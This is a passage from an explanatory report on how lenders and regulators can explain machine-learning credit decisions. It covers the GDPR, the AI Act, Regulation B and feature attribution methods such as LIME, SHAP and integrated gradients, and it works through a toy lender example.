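This lender could give both reasons. A lender whose model uses 300 features has to leave most of them out, and its choice of average can determine which ones it tells the applicant about. The commentary's methods also assume a scorecard that awards points for each factor. A model made of decision trees or a neural network doesn't award points that way, so the lender first needs a feature-attribution method to estimate what each feature contributed. The commentary allows other methods if they give substantially similar results.

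The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these rules to machine learning in two circulars. In 2022 it told lenders that they may not use an algorithm so complex that they can't identify the specific reasons for a refusal. In 2023 it warned them against ticking the nearest box on the regulation's sample form. If a lender bases a decision on details of an applicant's spending, a reason such as "purchasing history" is too vague. The circulars only interpret the regulation, so lenders would owe specific and accurate reasons even without them.

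### What a supervisor can demand

Supervisors can use longer explanations than a phone customer could follow. Under the GDPR, data protection authorities can obtain all personal data and other information they need for their work, and their staff are bound by professional secrecy, which is why the CJEU could send the trade secrets to them.

The AI Act sets stricter conditions for access to source code. Under Article 74(13), as adopted in 2024, the authorities that police high-risk systems must make a reasoned request and show that they need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. They must first have exhausted the tests and audits they can do with the provider's data and documentation, or found them insufficient. The requirements that the system must meet are postponed until December 2027 for Annex III systems, so authorities will have little to check the code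 against before then.

Source code may not reveal much about a neural network without the weights, which Article 74(13) doesn't mention. Under Annex VII of the Act, notified bodies can ask to see a trained model and its parameters, including the weights, but again only after other reasonable means of checking have failed.

The Parliament and Council gave broader powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act for some systems, including those built into very large online platforms and search engines. The Office can order companies to provide access to their AI systems and explain them, and it can bring in independent auditors. It can also order a company to keep relevant data and documents that might otherwise be lost when a six-month retention period ends. Companies that disobey or supply misleading information can face fines.

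Bank supervisors are concerned instead with whether a model works across all of a bank's customers. A bank could follow SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's April 2026 guidance on validating models, and still be unable to tell one applicant why it refused her. It needs a separate process to meet its duties under Regulation B.

India's final model-risk guidance, dated 3 December 2026, accepts output testing where a model's internals are closed. A bank that can't inspect the weights of a vendor's model can still measure how often the model is wrong and for which customers. The bank can also look for a counterfactual for an applicant by changing her inputs and checking whether the result changes.

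The rules differ in who receives the explanation as well as in what it has to contain:

| Rule | Who receives the explanation | What it must cover | What would fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Person subject to an automated decision | The procedure and principles applied to her data | A counterfactual, plus the data used |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Loan applicant | The logic and risks of the processing, and its effects on the decision | A counterfactual or feature attribution, in plain words |
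| AI Act, Article 86 | Person affected by a high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | An account of the whole procedure, including what staff did |
| Regulation B, section 1002.9 | Refused borrower | The specific principal reasons | A short feature attribution |
| AI Act, Article 74(13) | Market surveillance authority | Whether the system meets the Act's requirements | Documents and tests, then source code |

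None of these rules obliges an organisation to give an affected person the model's weights.

### Do technical explanations meet the law only on paper?

Górski argues that technical explanations produce a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally complies with its transparency duties but the customer learns nothing she can use. Researchers designed most explanation methods to help developers find bugs and improve models. A refused borrower who receives a list of weights has to work out what it means for her application.

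Górski would have lenders give a justification instead. It would state the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and argue from them to the decision. Górski compares lenders to judges, who have to give reasons that stand up in law but aren't expected to describe their neurons firing or their mood on the day. Just as a judge can't simply report that an expert witness has decided the case, a bank shouldn't be able to justify a decision simply by citing a credit score it bought.

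Some of the evidence for this comes from Górski's own studies with colleagues. They showed lawyers text in which the software had marked the words that most affected its classification, and the lawyers were unsure how to interpret the markings. Tax lawyers found technical explanations completely unlike the material they normally work with. These results are evidence against using highlighted words and raw scores as explanations. They are weaker evidence against a sentence such as "We would have approved you if your payment record were clean", which also comes from a technical method but which most borrowers would understand. Górski's complaint best fits formulas and general descriptions, which the CJEU and the Austrian authority have already rejected.

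The best reply to Górski is that a convincing justification may have nothing to do with why the model refused someone. A bank could write a well-argued letter about an applicant's debts when the model had lowered her score because of her address. Nobody could discover this from the letter. An investigator would have to test the model or examine how it used her data, which requires the technical methods Górski wants to keep away from consumers. The GDPR standard helps because it requires an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", not just a respectable reason for the outcome.

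One of Górski's own examples illustrates the risk. American courts allowed the makers of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, to keep its workings secret, partly because there was a separate rationale for the decision. The defendant was given that rationale but couldn't examine the score. Górski also proposes having a language model write justifications from the facts of the case and the output of explanation software, with logical rules to guard against invented facts. These justifications would still depend on the technical explanation. If the software misidentified the cause of a refusal, the language model would produce a persuasive justification based on the wrong reason.

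Górski is right that a faithful explanation can leave open whether a decision was lawful. Suppose a lender truthfully tells a 55-year-old that it would have approved him at 50. He knows that his age counted against him, but not whether the lender was entitled to use it. Under the European guidelines on automated decisions, which both Górski and the CJEU cite, organisations should explain why they consider each category of data pertinent. The lender would have to justify its use of age, and neither a counterfactual nor a feature attribution would provide that justification.

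## How feature attribution works

Feature attribution is probably the type of explanation auditors will encounter most often in finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75 percent of firms already used AI. Stephenson Harwood's *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI* reports that 81 percent of the respondents using AI also used an explanation method, and that feature importance and Shapley values were the most popular.

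Most attribution methods take information away from the model and measure how the output changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 methods fit this description. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which output they study and how they turn the results into one number per feature. Most models can't run with a feature such as income left blank, so the analyst has to replace it with something else.

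### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It explains one output by fitting a simple model to the complex model's behaviour on similar inputs. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make many altered versions of the input. For a text, LIME deletes random words. For a photograph, it greys out random patches.
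2. Submit each version to the model and record the output.
3. Weight each version by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between them and σ controls how fast the weight falls.
4. Select a limited number of features, and fit the linear model that has the smallest weighted squared error.

The result is a short list of features, each with a positive or negative coefficient.

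The toy lender has only eight possible applicants, so we can use all of them instead of a random sample. Let D² be the number of answers on which someone differs from the refused applicant, who has an adequate income, a blemished payment record and no savings. Choose σ so that each difference halves the weight. She then has a weight of 1, the three people who differ from her on one answer have a weight of 1/2 each, and so on. Under rule A (approve when 2I + R + S exceeds 2.5), the best-fitting linear model is:

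approval ≈ −0.296 + 0.556 I + 0.444 R + 0.444 S

Among people like her, a clean payment record and savings are therefore worth the same, and an adequate income is worth slightly more.

The linear model gives the applicant herself 0.259, although rule A's output for her is 0. It can't match the rule exactly, because under rule A a second good mark adds nothing once an applicant has an adequate income and one good mark. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that an analyst can measure how badly the linear model fits the altered versions and report this with the explanation. They also tested LIME on models simple enough that they knew which features mattered, at most ten per prediction. On average, LIME found more than 90 percent of those features.

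### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Suppose the staff arrive one at a time. An employee's Shapley value is the average change in profit when she arrives, taken over every possible order of arrival.

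Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used this idea to define SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). The features take the place of the employees, and the model's output takes the place of the profit. Let K be a set of features whose values we know, and let v(K) be the average output when those features have the applicant's values and the others vary as they do in some reference population. With n features, the score for feature i is:

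φᵢ = Σ [ |K|! (n − |K| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(K with i added) − v(K) ]

The sum runs over every set K that doesn't contain i, and |K| is the number of features in K. The second bracket is the change in the average output when we learn feature i. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the features in K come before i.

For the toy lender, take a reference population in which all eight combinations of features are equally likely. The average outputs are:

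| Known facts about the applicant | Approval rate, rule A | Approval rate, rule B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Adequate income | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Blemished record | 0.25 | 0 |
| No savings | 0.25 | 0 |
| Adequate income, blemished record | 0.5 | 0 |
| Adequate income, no savings | 0.5 | 0 |
| Blemished record, no savings | 0 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 |

Suppose we learn her income first, then her payment record, then her savings. Under rule A, the approval rate starts at 0.375 and rises to 0.75 when we learn that her income is adequate, a change of +0.375. Her blemished record lowers it to 0.5, and her lack of savings lowers it to 0. There are six possible orders:

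| Order | Income (I) | Payment record (R) | Savings (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, R, S | +0.375 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| I, S, R | +0.375 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| R, I, S | +0.25 | −0.125 | −0.5 |
| R, S, I | 0 | −0.125 | −0.25 |
| S, I, R | +0.25 | −0.5 | −0.125 |
| S, R, I | 0 | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| Average | +0.208 | −0.292 | −0.292 |

Every row adds up to −0.375, and so do the three averages. Under rule B, which requires all three good marks, the same calculation gives +0.042 for income and −0.083 each for payment record and savings. These add up to −0.125.

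### What the scores mean

Each score measures how much a feature contributed to the gap between this applicant's output and the average output in the reference population. Under rule A, the applicant's output is 0 and the average is 0.375, so the scores add up to −0.375. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines the scores in the same way, as contributions to the deviation from the average prediction. Using a different reference population can change the scores even if the model and the applicant stay the same.

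The gap is smaller under rule B because that rule refuses seven of the eight kinds of applicant. A refusal is therefore close to what we would expect before knowing anything about the applicant, so there is less to explain. The smaller gap doesn't mean that a blemished record does less harm under rule B.

The scores also don't predict what would happen if she changed something. A clean payment record would take her from refusal to approval under rule A, a change of 1, not 0.292, but would make no difference to the decision under rule B. In both sets of scores, her record and her savings contribute equally to the refusal, so a letter listing the main reasons without numbers would read the same under either rule.

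An auditor also needs to know whether the scores explain the decision or the total used to make it. For a linear model, Lundberg and Lee calculate a feature's score by multiplying its weight by the difference between the person's value and the average value. Under rule A, the applicant's total of 2I + R + S is 2, which is also the average across the eight combinations. Her scores are +1 for income, −0.5 for payment record and −0.5 for savings. They add up to 0, the difference between her total and the average, even though the lender refused her.

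The linear formula is closely related to the method in Regulation B's commentary that compares an applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants. For a scorecard that only adds up points, these differences are the Shapley values of the total score, with all applicants as the reference population. A lender that moves from a scorecard to a neural network can use SHAP to make the same comparison.

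### Why Shapley's formula

An analyst could divide up the gap in many ways. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list four conditions, known as axioms, that together leave only Shapley's formula:

- The scores add up to the whole gap.
- Features that have the same effect in every combination get the same score, as payment record and savings do here.
- A feature that never changes the average output gets zero.
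- If a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its scores are the sums of their scores.

Lundberg and Lee proved a version of this result for explanations that are linear models, including LIME's. They required that the explanation match the model's output for the person concerned, and that a feature missing from the input score zero. Their third requirement, consistency, is that a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. LIME can break these rules because the analyst chooses its closeness weights by judgement. In the example above, it broke the first rule by giving the applicant 0.259 when the model's output was 0.

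The proof takes the averages v(K) as given and covers only how to divide credit among the features. These averages depend on the reference population and on how the analyst removes a feature, so two analysts can follow the axioms and still report different scores.

### How to remove a feature

Chen and colleagues describe three common ways to fill in the features whose values we are treating as unknown:

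- Baseline: use the values of one chosen comparison case.
- Marginal: draw the values from people in the reference population, ignoring what we know about this applicant. Many papers call this "interventional".
- Conditional: draw them only from people who share the applicant's known features.

In the toy example, the marginal and conditional methods give the same scores because the features are independent, so knowing someone's income doesn't help predict her savings. In real data, income and savings are usually related, and the two methods then measure different things.

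Chen and colleagues cite a model that predicted mortality without using body mass index. The conditional method still gave body mass index a high score, because the index is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use. The marginal method gives a score of zero to any feature the model doesn't use.

An auditor who wants to debug a model will usually prefer the marginal method, since it shows which inputs affect the model's output. The conditional method can help investigate a suspected proxy. Goldman Sachs kept sex out of its Apple Card model, so the marginal score for sex would have been zero for every applicant. A conditional score could have shown whether the other features carried information about sex into the credit decisions. Computing it would have required data on applicants' sex, and a high score would have justified further investigation but not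 proved discrimination.

Conditional scores are also harder to calculate. If an applicant is 5.879 feet tall, hardly anyone else in the data will be exactly that height, so there is almost nobody to average over. Analysts therefore have to estimate the averages, often with a second model, and the accuracy of those estimates is hard to check. According to *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025), two popular programs, Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP, usually compute the marginal version.

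### The cost of an exact answer

Three features have eight subsets, few enough to work through by hand. Each additional feature doubles the number. Twenty features have about a million subsets, and for the 315 features in Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model, the number of subsets has 95 digits.

Auditors can avoid most of this work if the model consists of decision trees. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) introduced the TreeSHAP algorithm, which uses the structure of the trees to calculate exact values without going through every subset. Its running time grows with the product of the number of trees, the number of end points per tree and the square of the depth. For Rotterdam's 500 trees, with at most 512 end points each, that is roughly 20 million steps, which is little work for a computer.

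The shortcut works for the sum of the trees' outputs, but Marzouk and colleagues proved that exact Shapley values for a tree ensemble's final classification are intractable in general. An auditor of a model like Rotterdam's would therefore explain the sum and separately examine the cut-off that turns it into a classification.

Scores are harder still to calculate for neural networks. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) compares a standard program that goes through every subset with a new method that calculates guaranteed upper and lower limits for each score and gradually narrows them. On tabular data, the standard program ran out of memory beyond 2²⁰ subsets. The new method found exact values for up to 2²⁵ subsets, and useful limits for one dataset with 2⁶⁰. It failed to produce tight limits for three datasets with fewer features than that one, so the difficulty doesn't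 depend only on the number of features.

Most analysts estimate the values instead. One way is to try a random selection of orders and average the changes. Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses a regression like LIME's but replaces the closeness weights with:

weight = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

Here k is the number of features that keep the applicant's values, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. The formula gives the most weight to combinations that keep very few or nearly all of her features. If the analyst includes every combination, the regression's coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. If the analyst uses only a sample, the coefficients are estimates, and Boetius and colleagues note that a single run doesn't indicate how far off they might be. On one dataset, repeating Kernel SHAP 100 times to estimate the error took 346 seconds,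 while their exact method took 25 seconds.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast a model's output changes as one feature increases slightly. A neural network's operations let a computer calculate the gradients for all the features at once, so this kind of attribution requires the least computation. For a linear score, the gradients are the weights, so Rule A's total has gradients of 2, 1 and 1 for every applicant. The lender's yes-or-no decision has no useful gradient, because it stays the same until the total crosses the threshold and then jumps.

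Plain gradients fail when the output has levelled off. Suppose a lender's score rises steadily from 0 to 1 as income goes from €0 to €50,000, and stays at 1 above that. For an applicant who earns €100,000, the gradient is zero because a little more income would not change her score, even though the score is entirely due to her income.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to solve this problem. The analyst chooses a baseline input x′ that represents the absence of information, moves in a straight line from it to the actual input x, and adds up the gradients along the way:

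IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα, for α from 0 to 1

F is the model's output, and α is the fraction of the distance covered. If the baseline is an income of zero, the gradient is 1/50,000 per euro for the first half of the line and zero for the second half. The average is 1/100,000, and multiplying it by €100,000 gives income a score of 1. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the actual input and its output for the baseline.

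For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image as the baseline. For text, they suggested setting every word's numerical representation to zero. There is no obvious baseline for a loan applicant, so the choice needs justification.

In practice, a computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations. The Shapley calculation for an image of 100 by 100 pixels would require running the model 10,000 times for a single ordering of the features.

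Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even with the same baseline. Suppose a lender gives a couple the lower of the two partners' ratings, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients raise both ratings together in a straight line from the baseline. The first partner's rating is always the lower along this line, so it gets all the credit. The Shapley calculation raises the ratings one at a time, and the couple's rating stays at zero until both have risen. Each partner's rating rises last in one of the two possible orders, so each gets half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective.

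They also argued that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only theirs always treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that other researchers later found counterexamples to the earlier paper's uniqueness claims. They give four new sets of axioms that do single out integrated gradients within a class of methods.

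### What the auditor needs

| Method | Access to the model | What the analyst chooses | What the scores describe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Black-box | How to alter the input, and what counts as close | The slope of a linear model fitted nearby |
| Kernel SHAP | Black-box | The reference population | Estimated shares of the gap from the average |
| TreeSHAP | The trees themselves | How to remove features, and the reference data | Exact shares of the gap from the average |
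| Gradients | White-box | Which output to explain | The effect of a very small change |
| Integrated gradients | White-box | The baseline | Shares of the gap from the baseline |

LIME and Kernel SHAP need only black-box access, but the auditor may have to make many queries. Explaining one decision by testing 2,000 combinations of features against 100 people from the reference population takes 200,000 runs of the model. A refused applicant who is allowed only a few queries couldn't do this. Kernel SHAP also requires data on other people, which an outside auditor may not have even if the company doesn't limit her queries.

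Gradient methods require a model whose output changes smoothly, so they don't suit decision trees, whose output changes in jumps. Auditors can use gradient methods with "de facto" white-box access, which doesn't require a copy of the weights.

### From single decisions to the whole model

An auditor investigating an individual complaint can use the scores to decide what to check first. In a case like Aisha's refused mortgage, a large negative score for the debt-to-income ratio would be a reason to recalculate that ratio. The auditor can also compare the scores with the reasons in the bank's letter. If the letter cites a short credit history but that feature's score is close to zero, the bank should explain the discrepancy.

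To describe the whole model, analysts usually combine the scores from many decisions. They often average the sizes of the scores and ignore their signs, because positive and negative scores can cancel out. For the toy lender, each feature's signed scores across the eight combinations average to zero. Averaging the sizes instead gives 0.375 for income and 0.125 each for payment record and savings under rule A, and 0.125 for all three features under rule B.

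These averages show that rule A depends mainly on income and rule B treats the three features alike. But although income is the most important feature in rule A overall, it was the least important in the refused applicant's case, where it counted in her favour. An auditor who used the overall ranking to explain her refusal would give the wrong reason.

Averages that ignore sign also can't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output. An auditor can learn more by plotting each person's attribution score for a feature against the feature's value. Chen and colleagues do this for a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000, to reveal nonlinear effects and interactions between features. For Rotterdam's model, such a plot could have shown whether being a woman tended to raise the risk score, and which women's scores it raised most.

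A related method, SAGE, divides the model's accuracy among the features instead of its output. Sarpong and Commey explain that its scores measure how much each feature contributes to predictive performance across a dataset. An auditor could use SAGE to check whether an intrusive question on a benefits form improves the predictions, but she would need to know the actual outcome of each case, such as whether investigators found fraud.

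Ribeiro and colleagues' program, SP-LIME, helps a person understand a whole model by selecting a small set of explained decisions that together cover the most important features. Reading these explanations can expose a model that is accurate for the wrong reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell whether messages from online discussion groups were about Christianity or atheism, and it was right on 94 percent of test messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. On web pages on the same subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3 percent.

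In another experiment, they trained a classifier to recognise wolves by the snow in the background of the photographs. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten trusted the classifier at first, and three did after seeing LIME's explanations. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The same students answered both times, so a second look at the photographs may account for part of the change.

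## When feature attributions mislead

An analyst can compute a feature attribution correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. The scores depend on a comparison the analyst chooses, and models that behave differently can have identical scores.

### The choice of reference

The refused applicant's Shapley scores under rule A came from comparing her with a population in which all eight combinations of features were equally common. The lender could instead compare her with one approved applicant. Rule A approves three kinds of people, and each gives different scores:

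| Reference | Income | Payment record | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, all eight combinations | +0.208 | −0.292 | −0.292 |
| Approved, with all three good marks | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Approved, with income and a clean record | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Approved, with income and savings | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Her income gets credit in the first row because half of that population lacks an adequate income. It scores zero against the approved applicants because they all have adequate incomes, as she does. Rule A refuses everyone whose income is inadequate, so the zero doesn't mean that the lender ignores income.

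The last two rows matter most for a lender that must state its principal reasons. One attributes the refusal only to her payment record and the other only to her savings. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing refusal notices. It uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant's score and an approved reference profile's score, and reports the factors with the largest shares. The Wells Fargo researchers illustrated it with a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every feature. Shanklin and colleagues think a reference close to the passing mark is easier to justify, because the notice should tell the applicant where she fell short of approval. One of the two methods in Regulation B's commentary makes a similar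 comparison.

This narrows the choice but doesn't settle it. The people in the last two rows both only just pass, with totals of 3, but using them as references gives opposite reasons. Averaging the two results gives −0.5 each for payment record and savings and 0 for income, which is probably the fairest answer here. An auditor should find out which reference the lender used, then recompute the scores with another defensible one and see whether the stated reasons change.

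### Inputs that could not exist

Suppose a model uses both monthly and annual income. To calculate a marginal Shapley value, a program may combine an applicant's monthly income of €2,000 with someone else's annual income of €90,000. No such person exists and the training data contained no such case, but the model's output for this combination still goes into the average.

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example in which two features are always equal. Changing the model's outputs for inputs where the two features differ can change the SHAP scores without changing the output for any real case. Two lenders could therefore make the same decision about every real applicant and still get different explanations.

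*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of such inputs on models that detect network attacks. Traffic records follow strict rules. For example, a maximum can't be lower than the average. Standard LIME doesn't enforce these rules when it alters a record. The paper compares it with a version that samples more realistic values and repairs any record that breaks a rule.

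The experiment compared standard LIME with the new version on 12 combinations of model and dataset. In six of them, standard LIME picked the same top features on every run. With the new version, the average overlap between runs in those six fell from 1 to 0.575. The new version both changes the sampling and repairs the records, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. It does show that an explanation's repeatability can depend on how the analyst alters the inputs.

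The conditional method avoids impossible combinations, but it can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use, as it did with body mass index. Another remedy is to restrict the program to valid inputs. El-Mahmoud and colleagues proved that if two models give the same output for every valid input, a method confined to those inputs gives them the same explanation. Somebody still has to write the rules that define a valid input, and a record can satisfy every rule and still be very unlike any real one.

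### Different models with identical scores

If we again compare the refused applicant with someone who has all three good marks, rule A gives scores of 0, −0.5 and −0.5. Rule B, which requires all three good marks, gives the same scores. Under rule A, the refusal happens when the second bad mark is added, and under rule B when the first is added. Her payment record and savings each come first in half of the orders, so they share the blame equally under both rules. But a clean payment record would get her the loan under rule A and not under rule B.

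Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the full difference between the model's output and the reference output. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

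A model with one feature shows how completeness can make attributions misleading. Suppose a lender's score depends only on income, an applicant earning €40,000 scores 0.5, and the average score in the reference population is 0.4. Completeness then requires income's attribution to be 0.1, the difference between the two scores. The attribution is the same whether the score rises or falls with income around €40,000, as long as the average remains 0.4. The applicant therefore can't infer from a positive attribution that earning more would help.

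The theorem treats the auditor's question as a choice between two hypotheses, such as "a higher income would raise her score" and "a higher income would lower it". The auditor picks one after seeing only the attribution. Specificity is her chance of being right in the least favourable model for which the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is the same for the second. For any complete and linear method, and any way of reading its scores:

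specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin scores 0.5 on both, which already reaches this limit.

The proof requires a feature on a continuous scale and a reference that includes values outside the range the auditor is asking about. It also requires a class of models flexible enough to behave in any chosen way near the applicant and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this requirement, but linear models don't, and the usual attribution methods give the right answer for linear models. The toy lender's yes/no features also fall outside the theorem, although the lender's two rules show the same problem on a small scale.

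This is a worst-case result, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested models trained on real data. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular (including one on credit approval) and three of images. They then used attributions to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, perhaps because the networks trained on it were fairly simple. On images, no method did much better than guessing.

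The best remedy comes from the same experiment. To find out which direction was really better, the researchers changed one feature to 20 nearby values and ran the model on each. An auditor with black-box access can do the same instead of using an attribution. A guarantee requires more runs. For ten features that might matter jointly, and a model whose output can't change too abruptly, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would catch a meaningful effect more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. That is a tenth of the 200,000 runs in the earlier Kernel SHAP example, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

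### When an explanation tells the auditor something new

"The lender refused her because the model's output was a refusal" is perfectly faithful, and useless. Günther and colleagues wanted a definition that excludes such explanations. Start with all the models the auditor considers possible, given what she already knows. Keep those that give this applicant the output she received, and call that set F_predict. Then keep only those that would also have produced the same explanation, and call that smaller set F_explain. The explanation is informative if

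Rₙ(F_explain) < Rₙ(F_predict)

Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models in a set can match labels assigned by coin toss to n randomly drawn people. If F_explain can match random labels as well as F_predict can, the explanation has not narrowed down how the model treats other people, even if it has eliminated a few candidate models.

Whether an explanation passes depends heavily on what the auditor knew beforehand:

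| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the auditor also knows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function with bounded outputs | That the gradient is limited in size and changes slowly |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A limit on the tree's depth |

A function can have any gradient at one point and take almost any value a short distance away. Even a nearly linear model can have tiny, steep wiggles that make its gradient at one point meaningless. SHAP scores can also mislead, which is more surprising because SHAP averages over a much larger part of the input space. A deep enough tree can produce a specified set of SHAP scores for the applicant while isolating each of any finite number of other people in a tiny region and giving each person any output.

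These proofs already assume an honest provider and exact calculations, so good intentions and more computing power would not help, but more information about the model would. A developer could disclose a limit on the model's complexity, or guarantee that the explanation hardly changes within a stated distance of the applicant. Günther and colleagues show that such a guarantee can make a gradient informative when knowing only a limit on the gradient's size would not. Without such information, they find it hard to imagine that current methods could be appropriate under the EU's AI Act.

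That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the mathematics supports, because "not informative" has a narrow meaning here. SHAP is complete, so its scores and the applicant's output together reveal the model's average output, which an auditor may want to know. The definition also doesn't measure how much an "informative" explanation reveals. An auditor with Rotterdam's model file knew that each tree used at most nine questions, but the theorem about shallow trees covers a single tree, not a sum of 500.

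### Disagreement between methods and between tests

For the refused applicant under rule A, LIME gave income the largest coefficient, 0.556 against 0.444 for each of the other features, while SHAP gave income the smallest score in absolute value. Both calculations are correct, but LIME estimated how approval varies among similar people, whereas SHAP divided the difference between her result and the average among the features.

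Attribution methods often disagree on larger models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. El-Mahmoud and colleagues found a correlation of −0.137 between LIME's and SHAP's rankings for one neural network. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* shows that eight popular methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, all fit a simple function to the model, and traces their differences to the neighbourhoods and measures of error they use.

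An auditor can't tell whether an attribution is right by checking whether most methods agree on it. In El-Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the attributions from two methods had a correlation of 0.971 on one dataset. But both methods were applied to the same network and used the same rule for choosing a reference, so their agreement partly reflects that shared rule.

Faithfulness tests, which might seem a better way to choose between explanations, also give conflicting results. For example, the explanation "her blemished payment record" can be tested using the applicant who has all three good marks as the reference. One common test replaces the named feature with the reference value and checks whether the refusal goes away. Another keeps the named feature, replaces everything else and checks whether the refusal remains. The explanation passes only the first test under rule A and only the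 second under rule B.

Shanklin and colleagues proved that three widely used measures of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They analysed eight measures in all, which differ in which altered inputs they use, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how they combine the results. Unrealistic inputs can also affect faithfulness scores. When El-Mahmoud and colleagues switched to the rule-abiding version of LIME, its score changed sign in five of 12 comparisons.

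Shanklin and colleagues would have the auditor decide what an explanation is supposed to show and choose a test for that, rather than look for one correct measure. Their example shows how much this choice can matter. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4 points, but neither raises it alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 points equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either factor in the pair would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

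Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this problem but fail in other cases. If a lender adds a single penalty when either of two factors is bad, and both are, changing only one won't remove the penalty, so neither would appear on the notice. A lender therefore has to say which meaning of "principal reason" it uses and defend it. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, based on choices such as the reference, the meaning of a missing feature and how the analyst alters inputs. Such a checklist lets an outsider work out why two methods disagree, though it won't make them agree.

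### Tests with planted faults

Researchers can also train a model with a known fault and check whether attributions expose it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) did this in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* with a classifier of birds and dogs. They pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest, and the network learned to use the backgrounds. Shown only the backgrounds, it chose the matching label 97 percent of the time. The attribution maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered to the prediction, correctly emphasised the background.

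Wrong training labels were harder to detect from the maps. When the researchers mislabeled 10 percent of the training images, the maps for those images looked much like maps from a network trained on the right labels. Some methods that modify how gradients pass back through a network did worse. Their maps hardly changed when the researchers replaced the trained weights in the upper layers with random ones, so the maps could not have described what those layers had learned.

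People also struggled to use correct attribution maps. The researchers asked 54 participants to act as quality testers and rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a model for sale. When the maps came from integrated gradients, the median rating was 3 for both the sound model and the one that relied on backgrounds. Participants rejected models with other faults, but mainly because they could see wrong predictions.

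A bamboo background is easy to spot once an attribution map highlights it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. In one experiment, they used a network that estimated age groups from hand X-rays, and added a hospital tag to every training image of a child before puberty. In others, they planted a pattern of stripes or a blurred background instead.

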